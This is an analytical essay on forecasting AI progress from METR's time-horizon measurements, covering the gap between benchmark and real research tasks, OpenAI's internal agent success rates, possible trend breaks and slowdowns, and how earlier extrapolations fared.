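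If AI's time horizon grows at the same rate on every kind of work, a shorter horizon on one kind means a fixed delay. Work where the horizon is 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at 3.6 months per doubling and almost four at seven months. A thousandfold gap means three years or almost six. These delays are much longer than those from the January revision, so a forecaster's date depends more on whether research resembles METR's tasks than on which version of the task suite METR used.

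Part of the difference in level may come from the method used to set the human times. *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons from a separate machine-learning benchmark and finds that a single curve fits the growth from June 2023 to February 2026 remarkably well. Its human times are a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI assistance. On some of METR's machine-learning tasks, people could use AI. That help shortens the human times and therefore the horizons, so the two sets of hours aren't comparable even for equally capable models.

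For some work, task length is hardly a useful measure. Nguyen and Fithian point out that in METR's tests on understanding videos, the time people needed for a task was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found a similarly weak relationship in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers can still calculate a model's 50% horizon in such a domain, but if it doubled, they would learn little about which additional tasks the model can do.

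## Does progress on test tasks carry over to real research?

In November 2026, METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a work week. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its agents, working without human help, fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them. Both can be true because METR's tasks differ from the work inside an AI company. A forecaster who extends METR's trend to automated research needs to know how big this difference is and whether it is growing.

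### Why test tasks are easier

The instructions for METR's tasks specify what counts as success, but researchers often have to work that out for themselves. For example, a training run might go badly because of a bug, poor data or bad luck, and the researcher investigating it has to decide when an explanation is good enough to act on.

Research also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which ideas colleagues have already tried. METR's tasks can't require much of this, since the people it times are new to the project. Insiders were 5 to 18 times faster than such newcomers on METR's own code, a gap of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings.

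Finally, a program scores the test tasks, and passing them is easier than satisfying a reviewer who looks at the work as a whole. The program can check that code gives the right output, but not whether a colleague would want to maintain it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a finding from March that many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, would not be merged into the project.

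METR's messier tasks are more like real work, and agents do worse on them. In the comparison behind Jurkovic's 2025 forecast, this lag was smaller on tasks of more than an hour than on shorter ones, which is mildly reassuring for anyone extending the trend. But even METR's messy tasks are much tidier than a research project. When the best horizon was about an hour, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* noted that agents could not reliably do a remote executive assistant's job.

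The difference may also grow, because reinforcement learning rewards models according to a score, so companies can most easily train them on tasks that are easy to put in a test suite. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark on which models get no external tools. But Epoch had only about a year of data on that benchmark from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

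AI has also improved at work that only people can judge. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from their own occupations. The main question was whether a manager would accept the output without edits. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in summer 2025.

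Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimate. But in their data, making a task ten times as long lowers success by only 6.6 percentage points, so a modest gain in success translates into a large gain in task length. The failure rate takes more than two years to halve. The tasks are ordinary office work, chosen because a language model could plausibly help with them, so the results are better evidence that AI can improve without automatic scoring than that it is improving at research.

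### METR's judgment tasks

METR tried to measure research judgment more directly in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one exercise, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

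The first exercise is close to a sample of real research, because designing evaluations is METR's own job and the graders would have to use the results. A design can follow every instruction and still measure something nobody needs to know. A conventional test suite would miss this flaw because no program can detect it.

Grading philosophical arguments tests a narrower skill, the ability to tell good reasoning from bad without an experiment to settle the question. Researchers use this skill whenever they decide which of several proposals should get computing power. But grading philosophy is much less like their daily work than designing an evaluation is, and a model could be poor at philosophy and still good at picking experiments.

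Models are improving at evaluation design. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below" it. The staff found no design useful, so a design can presumably clear the bar without being worth using. A doubling time can't be calculated from verbal grades like these, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, a forecaster can learn from the judgment tasks that AI still lacks something, but not when AI will have it.

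### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has data on a much larger sample of real work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimates that agents completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, not measured times. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. This probably favors tasks with a clear result, such as fixing a bug. If agents do worse on tasks whose outcome is hard to judge, the published success rates are too high.

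Success also varies a lot by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. Overall success therefore depends on what researchers delegate. If a team delegated only these two kinds of work and agents improved at neither, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise overall success from 30% to 47%.

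OpenAI's task mix changed between March and October, which could have raised or lowered the success rate. By August, researchers were using agents much more to monitor runs, which agents do well. They were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which should lower the success rate. METR had a similar problem when it repeated its trial of AI coding tools. Some developers held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, and METR concluded that its raw data probably understated the tools' benefit.

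The median researcher's agent usage, at list prices, also rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts daily usage at up to $23,000 for top researchers. Most of the increase may have paid for additional tasks. But if some of it paid for more attempts at the same tasks, the agents succeeded more often partly because they used more computing power.

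Still, the success rate doubled in seven months, and researchers' choices seem unlikely to explain all of such a large change. But the 46% success rate covers only the part of research that people are already willing to hand over, and the rest may matter more for a forecast. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the agents' output in OpenAI's September data, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed in the fall still criticized the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, although they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

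### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend are far too aggressive. Naam estimates the 80% horizon of agents inside OpenAI, meaning the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. Naam then compares it with the 80% horizon expected on METR's tasks, given the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The expected horizon is 33 times the internal one.

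Google has begun to publish similar data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, from which Naam calculates a ratio of 41. Naam also compares both companies' internal horizons with that of the strongest model available anywhere on September 1. The conversion gives that model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

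Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers' need for tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, which leaves them with cleaner tasks than people meet at work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply, and that the gap is therefore widening.

OpenAI's two published bands allow a rough check. If tasks in the two bands last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the bands' geometric midpoints, then METR's logistic curve through the two October success rates gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, not far from Naam's 12 minutes.

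The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The internal 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grew by only 30% in seven months. The gap that Naam describes is widening mainly at the 80% success rate, where the estimate is also least certain because no published band covers tasks that short.

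### Impossible tasks

One reply to Naam is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. An agent may lack access to a system it needs, or a researcher may ask it to make an unworkable idea work. METR's suite contains few such tasks, because people have completed most of the tasks in it and METR removes the broken ones it finds.

Impossible tasks lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If a fifth of all delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would complete only 80% of them, and any real agent would have an 80% horizon of zero. The table repeats the calculation under different assumptions, with the horizon now defined as the task length at which agents complete 80% of the tasks that are possible.

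| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months |

Even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, correcting for this would make the October horizon only about five times as long, leaving most of a 33-fold gap unexplained. But growth would be much faster, with the internal 80% horizon doubling about every four months, nearly as fast as METR's. The reply therefore answers Naam's claim that the gap is widening much better than his claim that it is large.

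Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share of impossible tasks. It cannot exceed 21% for monitoring training runs, since agents complete 79% of those tasks, but it could be higher for experimental work, where many ideas fail no matter who tries them. Success rates on very short tasks would help narrow the estimate. If agents completed 95% of five-minute tasks, for example, at most 5% of tasks of that length could be impossible. Knowing how often OpenAI's researchers succeed at the tasks they delegate would help even more.

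### Converting the index to hours

Another reply is that the ECI is a poor guide to task length. The index has no natural unit, and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores in general may do no more than rank models. Time horizon rises exponentially with the index, so a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated hours.

METR's own measurements provide a check on Naam's factor of 33 that doesn't use the index. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6's is ten times. If GPT-6 Astra's ratio is between those two, its 80% horizon on METR's tasks is between four and ten hours, or 20 to 50 times the 12-minute horizon inside OpenAI. Naam's factor falls inside that range, so it doesn't depend on the conversion from the index.

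The factor of 133 is more doubtful. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would mean a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours on September 1, but METR's November figure for the recent models was about a work week. The 26.7-hour figure is probably several times too long.

A bigger problem is that the two sides of the comparison may count hours differently. METR's hours are those of a capable newcomer. If OpenAI's estimates refer to one of its own researchers, who knows the code and the project, the same work would take fewer hours. On METR's code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, and a difference that large would by itself reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Agents would then be nearly as good at real tasks as at test tasks of the same difficulty, and most of the gap would come from whose hours were counted. However, the 5-to-18-fold range comes from a small set of issues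 in one organization's code, and an AI classifier asked how long "a human" would take might not have estimated an insider's time.

### Is Anthropic ahead?

Naam has little data on Anthropic, whose models may be more useful for research than OpenAI's or Google's. This could account for part of the difference between 33 and 133, since the 133 compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company. It can't explain the 33, which Naam gets by converting the scores of the models OpenAI was using. Anthropic would avoid that gap only if its models' test results carried over better to real work, or if its researchers were better at delegating to them.

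According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it isn't comparable with the 26%. An agent could succeed at every task it received and still lead little of the research. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from using METR's assessment to test Naam's ratios.

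The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cautions against reading the rise as a step toward full automation. Anthropic's graph still showed zero at the highest level of automation. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalize. Neither a test made of separate tasks nor a company's log of delegated tasks can measure that work. If Narayanan is right, closing Naam's gap entirely would still not bring full automation.

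### What the gap does to the crossing date

If real tasks are always harder than test tasks by the same factor, AI reaches a given horizon on real tasks a fixed number of doublings later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling and almost three years at seven. At the faster rate, a constant gap of 33 would move a month-long horizon at 80% success from mid-2028 on METR's tasks to early 2030 on real research tasks.

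Some forecasters have already allowed for this difference. Lifland, for example, used a conversion factor of 20 in 2025. Raising it to 33 would add 0.7 doublings, or less than three months at the current rate. So Naam's ratio is a much stronger objection to treating METR's chart as a measure of real work than to forecasts that correct for the difference.

A widening gap is worse for a forecaster, because the horizon on real work then has a longer doubling time of its own. If D is a horizon's doubling time, the gap itself doubles every G months, where

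1/G = 1/D(test) − 1/D(real)

If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and OpenAI's internal horizon doubles every five months, as calculated from OpenAI's data at 50% success, the ratio between them doubles about every 13 months. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon was 2.2 hours in October, which is 6.2 doublings short of a month. Reaching a month-long horizon would take 22 months at METR's pace and 31 months at the internal pace. This nine-month difference would be larger if more doublings remained.

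OpenAI's four success rates hardly constrain the date when the time horizon at 80% success will reach a work month. Taken at face value, they imply a 16-minute horizon that doubles every 19 months and would reach a work month in about 2041. If 30% of the tasks are impossible, the same rates imply a 78-minute horizon that doubles about every four months and would reach a work month in the spring of 2029.

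Choosing between them would take a longer series, preferably one with a fixed mix of tasks. OpenAI could sample its researchers' past requests, have people confirm that each one is possible, and run every new model on them. This would still be a test suite, limited to requests that are fairly self-contained so that they can be rerun, but its tasks would at least come from the work that forecasters want to predict.

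## What could break the trend, and how soon would anyone notice?

Even a task suite drawn from real research requests would show only how fast time horizons have grown so far. To get a crossing date, a forecaster must also assume how fast they will keep growing, and the growth rate has already changed at least once. Forecasters call such a change a trend break if it lasts.

### The change of 2024

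The estimated doubling time is shorter when a forecaster starts the series later. The first three estimates below are from METR's January 2026 revision. The fourth is the figure Faisal relayed for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

| Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
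| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days (3.6 months) | 10-fold |

Part of the difference comes from a lull. On the January suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, which is half a doubling in 14 months. The frontier then gained six doublings in the 18 months to Claude Opus 4.5, or one every three months. A series that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the lull, so it has the steepest slope. But growth sped up even with the lull included. The horizon doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, compared with every six and a half months since 2019.

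Epoch AI compared curves and found a similar change in the ECI. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then rose two to three times as steeply as the other. On any single measure, several other curves did about as well, so Epoch doesn't give a precise growth rate.

A jump in the trend brings the forecast date for every later threshold forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope has more effect on the dates for distant thresholds.

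### What caused it?

Reinforcement learning at scale is the leading explanation, but Epoch cannot separate its effect from those of other changes that arrived in the same few months. Companies gave models more computing power while they worked on an answer, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration comes from WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark on which Epoch found no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work. However, WeirdML's record from before reasoning models is short, which weakens this evidence.

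According to Todd, Epoch dated the start of the faster trend in the ECI to early 2024, but OpenAI did not release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until that September. The estimated date could easily be several months off because the data are noisy. If the date is right, something other than reasoning models had already begun to speed up progress.

Growth in total computing power doesn't explain the change. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reconstructed how much computing power OpenAI bought for research and training, and found that it grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. Companies may, however, have got more out of their computing power by moving some of it to reinforcement learning.

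Nguyen and Fithian found an easy range between two and 30 minutes, a measurement artifact that could have exaggerated the change. The rise from GPT-4o's five minutes to 30 is within that range and accounts for 2.6 of the six doublings after the lull.

Two checks suggest that the artifact is not the main explanation for the faster growth. First, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy range in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour, and the horizon still doubled every 3.7 months between that model and Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later. Second, Nguyen and Fithian's own ability scores, which account for the easy range, match METR's plot almost exactly. If the easy range had produced the faster growth, that growth should have largely disappeared from their scores.

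AI contributed too little to research in 2024 to matter much. Jurkovic estimated that it increased algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% over 2022–2024. Even in spring 2026, Todd estimated that AI made researchers perhaps 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

AI is a much better explanation for the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic after October 2025. Mowshowitz gives METR's baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, which already includes most of the faster growth that began in 2024. Anthropic's doubled pace would therefore be a second trend break.

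Public time horizons do not clearly show a second break. The frontier horizon doubled roughly every four months in the year to November 2026, no faster than in 2025. But this comparison is very imprecise. The doubling time since Claude Opus 4.5 would be about three months if that model's true horizon was at the bottom of its 95% interval, and about seven months if it was at the top.

The first sign of the second break was just as ambiguous. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index. In the spring, Todd considered four explanations: a fluke, an unusually large training run, general skill at long tasks, and AI speeding up research. He thought the first two were most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large.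 METR has since become confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but it needed the company's internal data to reach that conclusion.

### Slower growth in computing power

Companies may not be able to keep increasing their computing power at the present rate. Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much this would slow the growth of time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. If computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same rate g, the horizon grows at the rate

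g(horizon) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and λ/β measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. Both are constants, so if computing power grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast and takes twice as long to double.

The model requires γ to be the same for small and large AI models. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share algorithms but differ in computing power. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its computing power. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means doubling effective compute makes the horizon 37% longer. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. Most of the horizons were also inferred from other benchmarks, so the test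 is only modest evidence that γ is constant.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, a month-long horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of the 2029 predicted by simple extrapolation. At 80% success the delay is longer, at seven years, because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays grow, and even a week-long horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

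Growth has been faster since then, so these delays matter less for the nearer thresholds. The frontier time horizon reached about a work week in November 2026, and at 3.6 months per doubling it would reach a work month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown. By January 2028 it would be about 600 hours. If the growth rate of computing power halved then, reaching a work year of 2,000 hours would take another 13 months instead of six, which would move the date from mid-2028 to early 2029.

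The recent speed-up also weakens the evidence for the model. Whitfill and colleagues derived their rule from the observation that horizons and computing power had both grown at constant rates. If horizon growth sped up while growth in computing power did not, the two are not strictly proportional, and a slowdown in computing power might have a smaller effect than the rule predicts.

More important, the main model leaves out research labor, so AI in the model cannot speed up its own development. In a version that includes labor and assumes OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power reduces horizon growth by about 45%. If computing power had been growing 3.3-fold a year before the slowdown, effective labor would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to offset it, given that version's parameters.

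Whether AI can supply that much labor depends on the size of the labor uplift, which is disputed. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 2 in February 2026 and a median of 12 in a later informal poll, which would be more than enough. The uplift of 1.3 that Tadepalli calculated from OpenAI's survey would be far too small.

### When one-time gains run out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) raised the possibility that training models to act as agents gave only a one-time boost. If so, growth will slow once companies have made the easy improvements.

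Reinforcement learning has an arithmetic limit too, because the compute used for it can grow faster than total training compute only while it is a small share of that total. If it starts at 3% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 3.3-fold, its share triples every year and passes 80% after three years. After that, it can grow only slightly faster than the total, and the extra progress from expanding it ends. The timing depends on the starting share, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

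The 50% horizon shows no sign of slowing yet. The 80% horizon may be slowing, since it grew less than half as much as the 50% horizon between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. AI might be learning to succeed occasionally at longer tasks without becoming much more reliable.

However, much of that difference may come from how METR fits its curve. In a March note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only removed failures, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow. With the changed results, the 80% horizon would have grown about eightfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 50% horizon about ninefold, which leaves little evidence of a slowdown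 at either success rate.

### Can early data reveal a ceiling?

Some researchers argue that the slowdown has already begun. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with two S-curves (sigmoids), one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning. Growth on an S-curve speeds up until an inflection point and then slows. The fit puts the inflection point for base models just after the release of o1-preview in September 2024 and the one for reasoning in the near future, after which it projects that progress will level off. Of the three growth shapes the paper compares, the S-curve has by far the smallest error.

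The plateau is an assumption, as the paper acknowledges: its model has progress level off unless there are significant breakthroughs. The data determine only when that happens, and early data determine it very poorly. If E is the horizon that an exponential trend would give and K is the ceiling, a simple S-curve gives

h = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is small compared with K, the denominator is close to 1 and the two curves are almost identical. When the exponential reaches 40 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours would be at 39.6 hours, and one with a ceiling of 400 hours would be at 36.4. A 10% measurement error is therefore enough to hide a ceiling of 400 hours, or ten work weeks, and METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The S-curve falls a factor of two below the exponential only when E equals K. The horizon is then at half its ceiling, which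 is the curve's inflection point.

This allows a rough check of the prediction. On a simple S-curve, an inflection at Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would mean a ceiling of 24 hours, which the frontier passed within nine months. The paper's combined curve may have a different ceiling, and its "near future" could still lie ahead. But a 40-hour horizon that is still doubling every 3.6 months counts against an early plateau.

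A supporter of S-curves could reply that another breakthrough has added a new curve. The whole trend may well work this way, with base models, reinforcement learning and whatever comes next each rising and leveling off in turn. The sum can look exponential as long as new methods keep arriving, but nobody can tell from past data points whether the next one will arrive in time. Epoch's test doesn't settle this either, because none of its eight candidate curves was an S-curve.

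A plateau can also come from the choice of scale. Scores on any fixed benchmark must level off by 100%, even if AI keeps improving. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the lack of a natural unit undermines claims that AI is "hitting the wall" as well as claims that it is accelerating. A claim that time horizons will stop growing before they reach a given number of hours avoids this problem and is testable.

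### Deliberate pacing

AI companies could also slow the trend on purpose. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). He published another essay on November 30 (covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz, 2026). Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of at least 60 to 90 days.

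Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the delay stops one training run while the rest of the research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's takeoff model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

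| Measure | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

The first two columns are Lifland's estimates and the last is Gould and Bostock's. The two sets of estimates are not independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modeling. Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

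Waiting periods have limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that current proposals would gain less time than that. Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

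On METR's chart, a model released six weeks late would appear about 0.4 doublings below the trend line. The delay wouldn't change the line's later slope, and the frontier might not fall behind at all if another company released an equally good model on time. Repeated delays, however, could lower the growth rate because they weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

### How long could a slowdown go unnoticed?

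Suppose the horizon is 40 hours and its doubling time suddenly lengthens from four months to seven. This table compares the old path with the new one.

| Months after the change | Old path | New path | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 hours | 54 hours | 0.3 |
| 6 | 113 hours | 72 hours | 0.6 |
| 9 | 190 hours | 98 hours | 1.0 |
| 12 | 320 hours | 131 hours | 1.3 |

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, so its top was 1.2 doublings above the estimate. If a new model on the slower path had a similarly wide interval, the old path would stay inside it for about 11 months. Even if growth stopped completely, a single measurement would not reveal it for almost five months.

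A slowdown takes much longer to notice when the test suite is saturated. The upper end of Cotra's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, 2.5 doublings above the estimate. With an interval that wide, the slowdown in the example would go unnoticed for almost two years.

Forecasters can do better by comparing several models. Errors that all models share hardly affect the slope, so forecasters know the slope better than the level, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, is likewise much narrower than its interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon.

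A change in the trend's slope still takes time to measure. Suppose a frontier model appears every two months and its time horizon scatters independently around the trend by 0.4 doublings, or about a third. Distinguishing a seven-month doubling time from a four-month one at two standard errors would take around 11 months of releases, or about seven months with half as much scatter. METR then needs at least one or two weeks to test each model, and it skips some.

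Errors that affect only the newest models are the most troublesome, because they change the slope at the end of the trend line. In the March note, METR estimated that about 80% of expert guesses at a task's length fall within a factor of four of the true value. The longest listed times are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. Models near the suite's upper limit would then get time horizons that are too long.

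To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to zero noise. This correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes but hardly changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The reduction is very uncertain, but it amounts to 0.65 doublings. That is as large as the gap six months into the example, so an error of that size could hide a real slowdown for half a year. Longer tasks, like those METR added in November, reduce the problem until models can complete those too.

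The break of 2024 took even longer to confirm. METR noticed faster growth in March 2025 but had data from only six models. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much. In January 2026, METR's revised suite gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Epoch published its comparison of curves in April 2026, 19 months after the release of o1-preview.

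Some slowdowns would be easier to anticipate than to measure. Companies plan their computing power years ahead, and OpenAI's 2025 projections already included the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modeled. Companies can also announce a pause on the day it starts. If gains from reinforcement learning ran out, no published plan would show it in advance, so outsiders would have to detect the slowdown in the time horizons themselves.

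## How have earlier extrapolations fared?

Forecasters began extending METR's trend in March 2025, so several of their forecasts can now be checked. Errors in forecasts of task length are naturally measured in doublings. An error of one doubling means the real horizon was twice the predicted one if the forecast was too low, or half of it if the forecast was too high.

Most outcomes for 2026 depend on one figure, the roughly 40 hours that Faisal cites for GPT-6 Astra from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. The table dates that figure to September because *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists the model among that month's releases. The paper is mainly about whether companies will build software instead of buying it, but it also extends METR's trend. METR and Greenblatt published growth rates, and the table applies each rate to the best model of the time.

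| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, seven-month trend | March 2025 | 6 hours in September 2026 | about 40 hours | 2.7 doublings too low |
| Greenblatt, fast progress he thought possible | early 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.8 doublings too high |
| Greenblatt, revised | August 2025 | 12 hours in September 2026 | about 40 hours | 1.7 doublings too low |
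| *AI 2027*, coding benchmark | April 2025 | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | several months too early |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon | April 2025 | about 120 hours by end of 2026 | about 7 hours in September | 4 doublings too high so far |
| *AI 2027*, progress 1.7 times as fast because of AI | April 2025 | about April 2027 | about November 2026 | 5 months too late |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | about 40 hours in September | 0.7 doublings too low so far |
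| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | over 100 hours by end of 2026 | about 40 hours in September | 1.3 doublings too high so far |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's version | August 2026 | under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | about 1.7-fold | in the top 4% of the forecast |
| Malo and colleagues, trend since 2023 | October 2026 | 40 hours in December 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months too late |
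| Malo and colleagues, trend since 2019 | October 2026 | 40 hours in November 2027 | September 2026 | 14 months too late |

### Straight lines

The simplest forecast in March 2025 was to extend METR's seven-month doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, so the trend implied 2.4 hours by November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 4.8 hours, one doubling above the forecast. This is the fairest test of the trend, because METR had not yet changed its task suite. The gap grew to about two doublings with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 2.7 with GPT-6 Astra, although METR measured those models on newer suites. At seven months per doubling, frontier models would not have reached a 40-hour horizon until April 2028.

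METR's second forecast in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* used only the six models from 2024 and 2025. The dates it gave for reaching a month-long horizon imply a doubling time of roughly three to five months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have been about 25 hours in September 2026, only 0.7 doublings too low. The forecast from the longer series, which had seemed the more cautious choice, was much less accurate.

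But a short series doesn't always do better. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024, and the next eight frontier models all had longer horizons than it predicted, by a median factor of 3.6 (1.8 doublings). The line was too shallow because those two years include the lull between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. METR's second forecast did well partly because its series left out most of that lull.

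This was a back-test, so Malo and colleagues already had the results they were trying to predict. They also used horizons from METR's January 2026 suite, which no forecaster had at the end of 2024. They warn that the choice of models and changes in the tasks may have affected the comparison. The eight misses count as only one, because a single speed-up would lift every later model above the line.

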